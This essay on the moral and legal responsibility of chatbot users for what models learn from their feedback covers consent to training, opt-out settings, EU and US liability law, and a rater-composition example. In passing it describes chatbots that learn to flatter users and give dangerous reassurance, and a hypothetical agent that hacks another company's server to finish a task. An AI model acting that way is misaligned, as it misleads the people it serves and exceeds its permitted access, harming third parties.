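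Critics can reply that this extra care largely disappeared when just one other person shared the training, and that popular products learn from millions. People who think their feedback hardly matters may still have a duty, for the reasons philosophers give against the inefficacy objection, but they may not act on it. Klockmann and colleagues themselves doubt that reminders are enough. They also want designers to build general ethical principles into AI systems and have people check the training data and the systems' decisions, which only developers can do.

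An appeal to users also has to be honest. Telling people that they are teaching a chatbot might make them more careful, but adding that hundreds of millions of others are teaching it too might undo the effect. Developers could avoid this problem on rarely rated topics, where the MIT experiments suggest one person's influence can be large. If few people had rated answers about a certain drug, a chatbot could truthfully tell the pharmacist so. It is unclear whether this would make her more careful, but it would tell her about the kind of influence that mattered to the dictators.

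Everyday users probably think about training much less than people in an experiment do. Players in the ultimatum game saw a reminder in every round. Players in the dictator game had to answer questions about the rules correctly before they could start, and they could see what each choice would cost the other person. Someone watching videos gets no such reminder and doesn't see anyone lose money. The experiments also studied deliberate choices, which are much more like giving a thumbs-up than watching part of a video.

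### Who presses the buttons

Surveys provide a rough picture of who gives feedback outside the laboratory. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in 2023. Of these, 76% had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, 63% had judged whether a regenerated answer was better than the original, and 29% had written comments. More than half of those who had used the buttons said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT.

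These figures are almost certainly higher than for users in general, because the researchers were looking for people who had given feedback. More than three-quarters of the respondents were between 18 and 34, 63% were men, and about a fifth had worked in AI, machine learning or data science. People may also overestimate how often they press a button. When engineers at Meta counted, about one message in a thousand had received a heart, although hearts record only approval and most conversations contain several messages.

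Of the 152 people who had written comments, the largest group said their main reason was to contribute to the development of AI. Raising a social or ethical concern was the least common of the reasons listed. These users seem to see themselves as helping to build something, which is close to the attitude De Kai wants, but they were thinking more about how well ChatGPT performed than about harm it might do to others. They also had little sign that their comments mattered. Only 11% had received any follow-up from OpenAI, and almost half neither agreed nor disagreed that the company had dealt with their reasons for writing. If people take less care when they feel that their contribution will go unnoticed among so many others, a developer that never responds may be encouraging carelessness.

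Daily users were somewhat more likely to use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and people who had used other AI tools were somewhat more likely to write comments. A campaign for better feedback would therefore probably reach enthusiasts first, and their wishes may differ from those of people who use a chatbot once a month. Of the 78 respondents who had not used any of the feedback options, about a third said they didn't know they could, which was the most common reason.

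Some people who know how to influence a system prefer not to. Many participants in the music experiment by Cen and colleagues said they did not try to steer recommendations in everyday life because they did not want to manipulate the algorithm. They might see De Kai's advice to click on worthy articles as a request to mislead the system about what they like.

### Whom people hold responsible

Users may be less willing to take responsibility if they think it belongs to someone else. Recent studies of public attitudes mostly concern harm that AI systems do and do not cover responsibility for what the systems learned from feedback, but they give some idea of how people divide responsibility between companies and users.

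In one scenario in *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative chatbot behaviour, 22 people held the company responsible, eight blamed the model and two blamed the user. Those who blamed users thought people should stay alert and not simply trust a chatbot. Participants were more likely to blame the model or its users when they had not noticed the manipulation or had come to see it as normal. Flattery is also easy to miss, so people may blame users for it more than the facts justify.

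Participants in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) also rated the human user as less responsible when the story included the developer, while their view of the AI hardly changed. The drop was significant when the AI had a medium degree of independence and smaller when it had little.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had played a part in some harm, such as a bad weight-loss plan or a loss of data. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself, and 36% of them gave some of it to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI cannot be legally at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Some of the AI's share moved to the user or the victim in between 27% and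 73% of the judgements that had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers counted.

The users in these cases had put an AI to work, whereas Ana only rated an AI's answers, so the percentages do not apply to her. But people looking for someone to blame could easily treat her the same way, because her click is much easier to picture than a developer's choice of weights. They might still not want her to pay. In earlier research by Lima and colleagues, which Nguyen and colleagues cite, people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, but expected developers to pay more.

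## Does consent to data use make users responsible?

One argument for holding chatbot users responsible is that they agreed to take part. A ChatGPT user accepted OpenAI's terms when she opened her account, and she could have switched training off afterwards. On this view, if she left it on, she accepted some responsibility for what the model learned from her. The argument assumes both that she really agreed and that agreeing to the use of her data makes her answerable for the results, and either assumption could be true without the other.

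### What valid consent requires

Consent can permit an act that would otherwise wrong someone. Surgery, for example, would be assault without the patient's consent. The Belmont Report, a 1979 American statement of research ethics, requires information, comprehension and voluntariness for consent. For chatbot training, this means the developer must give users the relevant facts, users must understand them, and refusing must not put users at too great a disadvantage.

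The conditions for valid consent resemble the knowledge and control conditions for blame. A user who doesn't realise that her chats train a shared model has not validly consented to the training, and she also lacks the knowledge that would make her blameworthy for the result. A developer that keeps its practices obscure therefore weakens both its permission to use the data and the case for blaming the people who supplied it.

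### What developers tell their users

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, analysed 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which by some estimates together have nearly 90% of the American chatbot market. They found that all six companies appear to train on users' chats by default. The evidence was weakest for Amazon, whose privacy policy did not mention AI training, so the team relied on a notice in Amazon's Nova chatbot saying that the company might review and keep conversations to improve its services, "including AI models."

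The companies had published most of the relevant facts, but not in one place. King and colleagues needed six documents to work out OpenAI's practices. For nearly every company, they found that secondary pages described practices the main privacy policy left out. Most companies email customers about substantial changes to the main policy, but not about changes to the secondary pages. The researchers found the documents difficult to work through, so ordinary users can hardly be blamed for failing to do so.

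In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) compared the policies and settings of five chatbots in February 2026, including Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok.

| Chatbot | Trains on consumer chats by default | What changes if a user opts out | Can feedback override the opt-out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | History stays available | Yes, for the whole conversation |
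| Gemini | Generally, while "Keep Activity" is on | New chats no longer stay in the history | Google may still use the feedback |
| Claude | Yes, since September 2025 | Storage falls from up to five years to 30 days | Not reported |
| Grok | Yes | Grok remains available | Yes, for the whole conversation |
| DeepSeek | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

There is less evidence about what users understand. Christakis cites British research in which 76% of chatbot users lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks, though his notes credit the figure to two different papers. He points out that no large, representative survey has asked people what they think happens to their conversations. The available evidence suggests that many users do not meet the comprehension condition, but it does not show how many.

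### A thumbs-up after an opt-out

The feedback override is the hardest of these practices to reconcile with consent. A single thumbs-up or thumbs-down can release a whole conversation for training. OpenAI explains the rule on its help page. According to Christakis, xAI also explains its version on a help page, but not beside the opt-out setting.

The companies have a reasonable defence, since rating is optional, both companies disclose the rule, and a rating is of little use for training without the conversation it refers to. But a general refusal clearly states what someone wants, and a small gesture like a rating should not cancel it unless she knows that it will.

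Most feedback tools give people little information when they click. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 products with generative AI features, 32 of which asked for feedback. Most did not indicate how the company would use the feedback, who would see it or what other data would go with it. When a product had a notice, it usually appeared only after the user had clicked thumbs up or down, and in some cases after the product had already sent the vote.

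The team also asked 13 eBay users to try a prototype feedback form. Many expected a thumbs-down to send eBay the AI's answer and the exchange that led to it, which gives OpenAI's defence some support. Only two mentioned that the feedback might include data they had not entered, such as their location or purchase history. The sample was small. eBay funded the research and employs two of the paper's four authors.

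The override also affects what a user can fairly be held responsible for. Someone who has switched training off has good reason to believe that her clicks will not change other people's answers. If she then gives a thumbs-up to a flattering reply because it cheered her up, she has not ignored the risk to other people, since she took a precaution against it that the developer's rule undid.

### The price of refusing

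Christakis argues that consent is less voluntary when refusing means losing a basic feature. In February 2026, people who did not want Google to train on their Gemini chats generally had to turn off "Keep Activity," so they could not easily return to earlier conversations. Someone who used Gemini to keep track of a long illness would have had to choose between easy access to those chats and keeping them out of training. He contrasts this with ChatGPT, which keeps a user's history whether or not the user allows training.

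Google has since begun to separate the two choices. McNeal (2026), in *Google Search will let you opt out of AI training*, reports that the company recently announced a Gemini setting that lets people keep their chat history while opting out of training. On 30 November, Google's *We're rolling out a new model training control for Search Services History* (2026) announced a similar setting for Search, Maps and Shopping history. This setting covers only future activity and will reach users over the coming months.

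Companies can also change the terms after people have come to rely on a product. Until September 2025, Anthropic did not train on consumer chats unless people submitted feedback, a policy that Christakis says had become a significant selling point. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users until 8 October to accept new terms and decide whether to allow training. After that date, they had to choose a setting to keep using Claude. Training was already switched on in the pop-up that presented the choice, so anyone who accepted the terms without changing the setting agreed to training.

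This was better than a change buried in a policy, because every continuing user saw the question and could refuse without losing any features. But the question was not neutral, and it also tied training to storage. Anthropic keeps the data for up to five years if a user allows training and for 30 days if she does not. A user might be happy to help train Claude but not want her conversations stored for up to five years. She can delete individual conversations, which Anthropic then excludes from future training, but she has to remember to do it.

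Google's change in the summer of 2026 relied more on presumed consent. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* reported that the company would train its AI by default on photos and other material that people upload through Search. According to Tom's Guide's *Google wants to train its AI on your search history*, the setting was on unless a person had already turned off the broader "Web & App Activity" setting. Google's *Find & manage Search Services History* adds that human reviewers help with some of this work, and that the company does not train generative AI on the search history of school and university accounts.

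A woman who photographs a rash to find out what it is has agreed to let Google search for matching images. If she never noticed the new setting, her silence is weak evidence that she also agreed to let Google train its AI on the photo.

### What a default can show

Developers rely heavily on users keeping the default settings. King and colleagues argue that most users will not opt out unless the company clearly prompts them or makes opting out very easy. They give no figure for how many users opt out, and public data on chatbot opt-outs are scarce.

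In the best-known experiment on defaults, reported in *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people online whether they would be organ donors. Of those who had to opt in, 42% agreed to donate. Of those who were donors unless they opted out, 82% stayed in. A third group had no default, and 79% of them agreed. Many people evidently accept whichever answer is already selected, so an unchanged setting is weak evidence of what a user wants.

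The third group's answers were close to the result under the opt-out rule, so perhaps most chatbot users would also agree to training if someone asked them. If so, a developer would lose little by asking. But people seem warier of training on sensitive chats than of organ donation, which is widely admired. Christakis cites a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of more than 2,000 Americans, in which 45% said chatbot companies should never store health information and fewer than 29% accepted its use for training.

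The wording of a choice can also push people towards one answer. OpenAI labels its training setting "Improve the model for everyone." King and colleagues call this guilt-shaming, because it presents a company's interest as a public good and makes refusal seem selfish. They are right that the label mentions only a benefit. But users can learn from it that training affects other people, which they need to know if anyone is to hold them responsible for those effects. A fairer label would add that the company may read and store the conversations, and that training does not always make a model better.

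Business customers rarely face this choice. OpenAI does not train on their data unless they opt in, and King and colleagues found that other developers typically exclude business data from training too. This suggests that developers can run chatbots without training on every customer's conversations, at least when the customer has enough bargaining power to insist.

### The case for training by default

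Developers argue that training on real conversations makes their products better for everyone. OpenAI writes that it makes its models more accurate, more capable and safer. Anthropic says that the data will help it detect scams and abuse, and will make its systems less likely to flag harmless conversations.

A default also brings in people who would never volunteer. If only enthusiasts opted in, a chatbot would learn mostly from their questions and tastes. King and colleagues quote Microsoft as saying that more diverse conversations help its models serve regional languages and cultures. A user whose language few others speak may benefit a good deal if those others leave training on.

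These are serious benefits, but the companies offer little public evidence of their size. Feedback can also make a model worse, as Meta's experiment with hearts showed. Improving safety may not require everyone's chats. Christakis notes that Anthropic may use conversations flagged by its safety systems to improve those systems, even if the user has opted out of training.

Users can opt out of the default for future conversations, but a company cannot reliably remove what a model has already learned from past ones. Anthropic warns that opting out may not affect training that has already begun. With Google Search, according to Tom's Guide, anonymised copies of people's data can remain for up to four years after they delete the originals. Developers can argue that the default does little harm because users can reverse it at any time, but opting out helps less if a user finds out about the training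 only after it has happened.

### Too many choices, and other people's secrets

Clearer notices would help, but the legal scholar Daniel Solove doubts that they would enable people to protect their privacy one choice at a time. In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), he argued that people often misunderstand the risks, and that even a well-informed, rational person would have too many organisations to deal with properly. Harm can also come from combining pieces of information that seemed trivial when the person gave them away. Nobody can weigh that risk in advance, because it depends on what else a company will collect and how it will analyse the data.

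In *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2021), Solove concludes that people who say they value privacy and then give their data away are not necessarily being inconsistent, because managing all of it would be an endless job. His argument fits AI products well. A user who had carefully read Anthropic's and Google's policies in May 2025 would have had to revisit Anthropic's that autumn and Google's in 2026, and she probably uses dozens of other services. By the same reasoning, it is unfair to treat each setting she never changed as a decision she must answer for.

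Consent also works badly when one person's data reveals something about another. Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority" in *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent* (2014). They give the example of the American retailer Target, which studied the shopping habits of women who had joined its baby registry and could then guess which other customers were pregnant without being told. King and colleagues note that language models can similarly infer personal facts about people who have never used them.

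It would be too harsh to hold the women who joined Target's baby registry responsible, even if their consent exposed other people. They wanted presents for their babies, could not have known what the retailer would find in their purchases, and each contributed only a little to the pattern. The better conclusion is that a company needs more than its customers' permission to justify inferences about everyone else.

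The case is different when a user directly shares another person's secret. Suppose a man pastes a friend's medical letter into a chatbot to ask what it means, with training switched on. His friend has not agreed to that, and he cannot agree for her. If he knew she would object, he has betrayed a confidence even if the model learns nothing from the letter. This is one of the few cases where accepting a chatbot's terms adds to a user's responsibility, and here he is responsible to his friend.

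### What agreement would change

Suppose Ana, who rewards a chatbot for praising her business plans, meets every condition of valid consent. She reads a clear notice, understands that her ratings will help train a model for other people, and freely leaves the setting on. She can no longer complain if the developer uses her data as described. But her consent does not waive the complaint of a stranger who agreed to nothing and loses his savings after the chatbot praises his hopeless plan.

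Ana's agreement also does not make her responsible for the developer's decisions. A client who authorises a lawyer to sign a contract for her has to honour it because the lawyer was acting on her behalf. But the developer acts on its own behalf when it weights Ana's ratings and releases the model. European data protection authorities likewise reject companies' attempts to pass their own duties to users through their terms.

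Blood donation is a closer comparison. A donor is not responsible if the hospital later gives her blood to a patient with an incompatible blood type, but she is responsible if she knowingly hid an infection when the nurse asked about her health. Her consent allowed the hospital to use her blood, but she still had a duty to be honest about what she was giving. Similarly, Ana isn't responsible for how the developer uses her ratings, but she should not knowingly supply bad ones.

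Informed consent still matters to Ana's responsibility because it shows she knew her ratings might reach strangers. Her agreement would count for more if she also knew the developer meant to do harm. If an app openly asked people for their chats to train a chatbot to swindle pensioners, those who agreed would be helping with the swindle. Ordinary chatbot users have not agreed to help a developer do harm.

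People can also be blameworthy without having consented. Tay's attackers, for example, would be just as blameworthy if none of them had read Microsoft's terms.

### Should a careful user opt out?

A conscientious user may have reasons both to withdraw from training and to stay. Suppose 1,000 people each rate one flattering answer from a chatbot. Of the 300 careful raters, 60 (20%) approve, and of the other 700, 420 (60%) approve, so the overall approval rate is 48%.

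Now suppose half of the careful raters opt out because they value their privacy, and also stop rating. The remaining 850 ratings include 30 approvals from careful people and 420 from the rest, so approval of flattery rises to a majority, about 53%, even though nobody has changed their opinion of it.

| Who leaves | Ratings left | Share approving of flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,000 | 48% |
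| 150 people at random | 850 | about 48% |
| 150 careful raters | 850 | about 53% |
| All 300 careful raters | 700 | 60% |

The numbers are invented, and the effect depends on careful raters being more likely to leave than others. That is plausible, since reading privacy settings and reading answers closely both take patience. But careful raters and people who guard their privacy may not overlap much. An engineer could be relaxed about her privacy but very strict about errors, and a private person might give a thumbs-up to any polite answer.

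A careful user has a reason to stay, because her ratings help balance other people's. Leaving would protect her but make the chatbot slightly worse for strangers. She may still want to leave because her conversations contain things she has good reason to keep private, including things about her family. She may also want to join a data strike, or not want to work unpaid for a company she distrusts.

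If one careful rater leaves, approval in this example rises only from 48% to about 48.03%, and the change would be far smaller among millions of users. Staying might require her to let a company store her conversations for years. So she has no general duty to stay, and nobody should blame her for the 53%. Her reason to stay is stronger if she knows a subject that few other people rate and can help without revealing anything private.

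The developer can deal with the imbalance more easily than users can. If it could tell which raters were careful, for example by checking some of their ratings against expert judgements, it could count each of the remaining 150 careful raters twice, which would bring approval back to 48%. It could also pay trained people to rate flattering answers, or give user approval less weight. With any of these measures, users would not have to give up their privacy to keep a chatbot honest.

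Users can sometimes avoid the dilemma too. ChatGPT's feedback override surprises uninformed users, but a user who understands it can switch training off and rate answers only in conversations she is happy to share. For example, she could correct a false claim about tax law but leave a conversation about her divorce unrated.

### A clearer feedback button

Christakis recommends that feedback never override an opt-out, or at least that the developer show a clear, unavoidable notice first. The notice is probably better. A complete ban would protect people who don't know the rule, but it would stop those who do from contributing a particular conversation. They would have to turn on training for everything or contribute nothing, which could drive away the careful raters in the example.

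He also wants developers to let users agree separately to chat history, storage time and training. King and colleagues go further and call for a law that would let developers train only on the chats of people who opt in. They also want developers to filter personal information out of chats by default. Requiring people to opt in would make consent more meaningful but would probably leave developers with fewer and less typical conversations. Requiring users to choose, with no answer selected in advance, might avoid some of that loss, as it did in the organ donation experiment.

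Frik and colleagues suggest a short notice beside the "Submit" button, with a link to a page that explains what happens to feedback rather than to a general privacy policy. They also suggest letting users see what they have sent and take it back within five to ten seconds. In the tests, several people could imagine using this option, for example after sending something in anger. But many did not notice the "Unsend" link until the researchers pointed it out, and some said they probably wouldn't read the privacy notice in real life. A developer should therefore ask users before sending a conversation for training instead of relying on them to take it back.

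Some of the team's advice serves the company more than the user. The team recommends friendly wording that stresses how users benefit and avoids scaring them. Such wording may well bring in more feedback, but valid consent also requires users to know what they are giving up.

When a user who has opted out of training clicks thumbs-up, a good design could ask only whether to include this conversation in training, and treat no response as "no". The notice could add that her rating may change the answers other people receive. Frik and colleagues found that most products do not say whether feedback trains the model for everyone or only adjusts it for the person who gave it. If the pharmacist who notices a wrong dose saw the notice beside the button, she would know that approving the answer might affect patients, and she could not claim ignorance if she approved it anyway.

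## How the law divides the burden

In both Europe and the United States, someone who loses money or health because of what an AI system learned can almost always sue only the developer, because ordinary users have hardly any legal duties concerning the ratings and clicks they supply. The two legal systems differ more over how much the developer owes and whether it can use users' own promises against them.

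### Personal data typed into a chatbot

In May 2024, a taskforce of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, rejected the argument that OpenAI's terms could make users responsible for what they type into ChatGPT. By the taskforce's reasoning, if a man pastes his friend's medical letter into ChatGPT and the model, after training on the letter, reveals the diagnosis to a stranger, OpenAI could not use its terms to shift responsibility to the man.

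The taskforce relied on fairness, a basic principle of the EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). According to Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*, it concluded that companies "should not transfer the risks of the enterprise to data subjects," the people whose data they use. It reasoned that a company can foresee that if anyone can use ChatGPT, people will eventually type personal data into it, whatever the terms say. If those data become part of the model and reach other people, OpenAI remains responsible and "should not argue that the input of certain personal data was prohibited." Miller and colleagues reasoned similarly about Tay.

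The law firm William Fry writes in *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB* that the taskforce essentially prohibited clauses that make users responsible for their inputs. This slightly overstates the taskforce's position, which concerned only compliance with the GDPR. A company's terms can still forbid people to upload pirated novels, but they can't relieve the company of its own duties under privacy law. Someone like the man who pasted the letter usually has no duties under the GDPR, because it does not cover purely personal activities.

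The taskforce described its conclusions as "preliminary views," and they are not formal guidance. Later decisions have not settled the matter. In November 2024, Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training its models without an adequate legal basis. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) calls this the only final decision by a European regulator about the period when ChatGPT was launched. The Court of Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the court ruled the case belonged to the Irish regulator, because Ireland had become OpenAI's European base before Italy imposed the fine. The court therefore did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law.

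According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (4 December 2026), several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their AI agents and similar tools could read. The regulator told them that this would breach the GDPR, and they promised not to do it. One of its concerns was that people who write to a friend probably don't know that the friend has given an agent access to the messages. The regulator required the companies, not the friend, to protect those people. It advised users to learn how to opt out of training but didn't require them to.

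Such agreements can change products quickly. Meta, for example, delayed training on Europeans' public posts by nearly a year after talks with the same regulator. But these agreements set no precedent for courts. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) distinguishes this kind of voluntary supervision from formal inquiries.

### Systems that keep learning

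The EU's AI Act regulates learned behaviour more directly, though only in some products. Its most detailed duties concern high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk of what the Act calls feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

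Suppose a hiring program slightly underrates applicants who have taken a career break. Recruiters interview the people it ranks highly, and the program then learns from who gets hired. Hardly anyone with a career break gets an interview, so the new data seem to confirm the original mistake. The recruiters may judge everyone they meet fairly and still make the program worse. As with Mühlhoff's dating site, the developer has to break the loop, perhaps by having recruiters interview some applicants the program ranked low.

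Article 15 also requires developers to protect high-risk systems against data poisoning, with measures to detect and respond to it where appropriate. Developers are therefore partly responsible for dealing with sabotage by others. Developers must keep monitoring these systems after release, and the Act's preamble gives continued learning as one reason. People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no matching duties, because the Act exempts them from its rules for organisations that use AI.

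*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies shortcomings in these provisions. Phrases such as "as far as possible" leave a developer room to argue that it did enough. The rule on feedback loops also leaves out most chatbots and video apps, which are not high-risk under the Act, so it would not have covered the update that made GPT-4o flatter people. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, but the Act does not specifically mention feedback loops there. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their recommender systems.

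Even the high-risk duties do not apply yet. Many of them were due to start in August 2026, but in July an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

### Compensation for defective software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, usually called the Product Liability Directive, entitles people injured by a defective product to compensation, whether or not the manufacturer was careless. Software counts as a product, and its developer counts as the manufacturer. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still governs earlier ones. For services released before then, such as ChatGPT, courts may have to decide whether a retrained model is a new product.

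Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take into account the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. The manufacturer of an ordinary product can escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. A developer cannot use that defence for software still under its control, and it has control if it authorises changes or is able to supply updates. If a chatbot released in January learns harmful behaviour from its users in March, a developer that can still update it cannot escape liability by showing that the behaviour arose after release. The directive therefore treats a manufacturer as in control for as long as it can send updates, whereas Matthias thought that learning gradually takes a machine out of its manufacturer's control.

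A developer can still avoid paying if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test concerns knowledge in general, so a company cannot rely on its own staff's ignorance. OpenAI would have struggled to use this defence for flattery, because it had already discussed that risk. Where the defence succeeds, the victim may have to bear the loss, so the directive leaves a small part of the responsibility gap open. The directive allows countries to abolish the defence, though any new exception to it must be limited to particular kinds of product.

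### A dangerous dose

Imagine a chatbot that trains on ratings from people with back pain, many of whom rate it higher when it reassures them. A new version tells a patient named Marek that he can safely take twice the usual dose of a painkiller. He follows the advice and damages his liver.

The directive covers personal injury, but it is less certain that a wrong answer makes the chatbot a defective product. In *Krone*, a 2021 case under the old directive, an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that the bad advice did not make the newspaper defective. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answers are also just information. Marek could reply that the newspaper only printed the advice, whereas the chatbot produced its answer because of how the developer had trained it. His reply seems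 better, but European courts will have to settle the point.

Marek must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but he does not have to find the users whose ratings caused the problem. If his claim is plausible, the court can make the developer disclose relevant evidence. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, but Marek shows that a defect or causal link is likely, the court must presume it exists unless the developer disproves it.

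Blaming the people who rated the answers would not help the developer, because the directive does not let a third party's contribution reduce what the manufacturer owes. If Marek's losses come to €50,000, he can claim the full amount from the developer whether the chatbot learned from well-meaning patients or from saboteurs. National law may let the developer recover some of the money from the saboteurs, but Marek doesn't have to find them. The rule fits Kiener's view that one person's responsibility does not shrink when others are responsible too.

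Marek's own fault can reduce his compensation. If he read the warning on the packet and ignored it, a court might hold him one-fifth to blame and award him €40,000. If his fault were more serious, it might award him nothing. The fact that he once gave a reassuring answer a good rating would hardly count, since one rating among so many probably made no difference to his injury. A court might take a harsher view if he had told the chatbot to leave out safety warnings, because that instruction would have changed the answers he received. The developer cannot use its terms of service to exclude or limit its liability to him under the directive.

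The stranger who lost his savings after a chatbot praised his hopeless plan would be worse off than Marek. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, so he would have to rely on national law and usually prove that the developer was at fault. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have made such claims easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed the resulting gaps and the case for trying again.

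### American terms of service

In the United States, contracts matter more. OpenAI's terms of use have long made users responsible for what they type and required them to promise that they have the rights to it. The terms forbid bypassing safety measures. They also limit what the company owes a user to $100 or what she paid in the previous year, whichever is greater. Courts do not always enforce such limits, especially when someone has been badly hurt. A user's promises to OpenAI don't make her liable to a stranger who later receives a bad answer, because he is not a party to the contract.

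The promises users make in a developer's terms can still weaken their own case. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. In its November reply, the company denied responsibility, arguing in part that he had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms. An EU court could also consider an injured person's fault, but breaking the terms would not be enough on its own. The developer would have to show that the person was at fault and that this fault helped cause the damage.

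In many American states, a jury can also divide fault among everyone who contributed, including third parties, and each defendant may pay only its own share of some losses. If a jury held saboteurs 30% responsible for Marek's injury, the developer might pay only 70% of those losses. The jurors in the study by Nguyen and colleagues shifted some fault to users and victims once they could no longer assign it to the AI, so a victim could lose a good deal of money this way. Since January 2026, California has at least barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

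### Design or speech?

American courts have had to decide whether harm from a feed comes from its design or from the posts it shows. Section 230, a federal law from 1996, generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), a federal appeals court applied it to a claim that Facebook's recommendations had helped radicalise the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston. The court treated choosing which posts to show as part of publishing them.

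Claims about design have done better. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. Her lawyers focused on features such as endless scrolling rather than particular posts. The verdict does not bind other courts, but it shows that a developer cannot count on jurors to blame the user for watching.

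Section 230 fits chatbots less well, because a chatbot generates its own answers. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let a mother whose son had died pursue product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over the design of its app, but not over the ideas expressed in it. The judge also declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no final ruling.

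These lawsuits were not about one user's feedback changing another user's answers. Such a claim would probably also concern design, specifically how the developer used the ratings. The victim would have to prove that this use led to his injury, which would be difficult without access to the company's records.

### Bills in Congress

Congress is considering changes that would make developers easier to sue. Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act in October 2026. It would help third parties bring claims against developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three House members, would go further. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

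This rule would naturally cover an AI agent that had learned from users' reactions to finish tasks by any means, and then broke into another company's server to finish one. The developer could not defend itself by proving that it never intended the attack. The sponsors seem to have such cases in mind, since in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs complains of models that "hack other companies' systems." It is less clear that the rule would help someone who loses money after believing a chatbot's flattering answer, because he is a user and the chatbot did nothing beyond answering him. The draft has one Republican supporter and is not law. Most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after it passed, but states could adopt stronger protections.

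### When users are liable

Deliberate sabotage is the clearest case in which a user could face legal consequences. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to send code or information to a computer in order to damage it without authorisation, and damage includes impairing the integrity of data or a program. The Act would almost certainly cover a hacker who broke into a developer's servers and altered its training data. It less clearly covers people who corrupt a chatbot by pressing thumbs-up, because the company invited them to press it. The company could more easily close their accounts or sue them for breaking its terms.

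A user can also become a manufacturer under the European directive by substantially modifying a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then putting it on the market. A man who downloads an open model, trains it on bad medical advice and sells access to it could owe Marek compensation himself. Ana's ratings do not make her a manufacturer, because the developer chooses to train on them, and changes that a manufacturer authorises remain under its control.

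People who rate answers honestly, or even carelessly, face little legal risk. Someone who sued Ana for negligence would usually have to prove that she owed him a duty of care and that her carelessness caused his loss. Causation is almost impossible to prove when nobody can find her rating in the model's weights. Users take a much greater legal risk when they act on an AI system's answers, and courts have penalised lawyers for citing false information from these systems.

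### Liability without blame

Under Calabresi's least-cost argument, a developer may have to compensate Marek even if it is not to blame, so its liability is weak evidence of moral guilt. The taskforce's reasoning is more useful in a moral argument because it concerns what a company could foresee, and it would be just as persuasive in a country without a privacy law.

Users' lack of legal liability is weak evidence that they have done nothing wrong. The law does not punish most lies between friends, and suing one rater among millions would cost far more than it could recover. A pharmacist who knowingly approves a wrong dose when rating an AI's answer probably owes the patient no compensation, but that does not excuse her.

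Legal duties, unlike moral ones, also depend on dates and political compromises. The developer of the hiring program has no duty under Article 15 to break the program's feedback loop until December 2027, but an applicant unfairly rejected before then has just as good a reason to complain.
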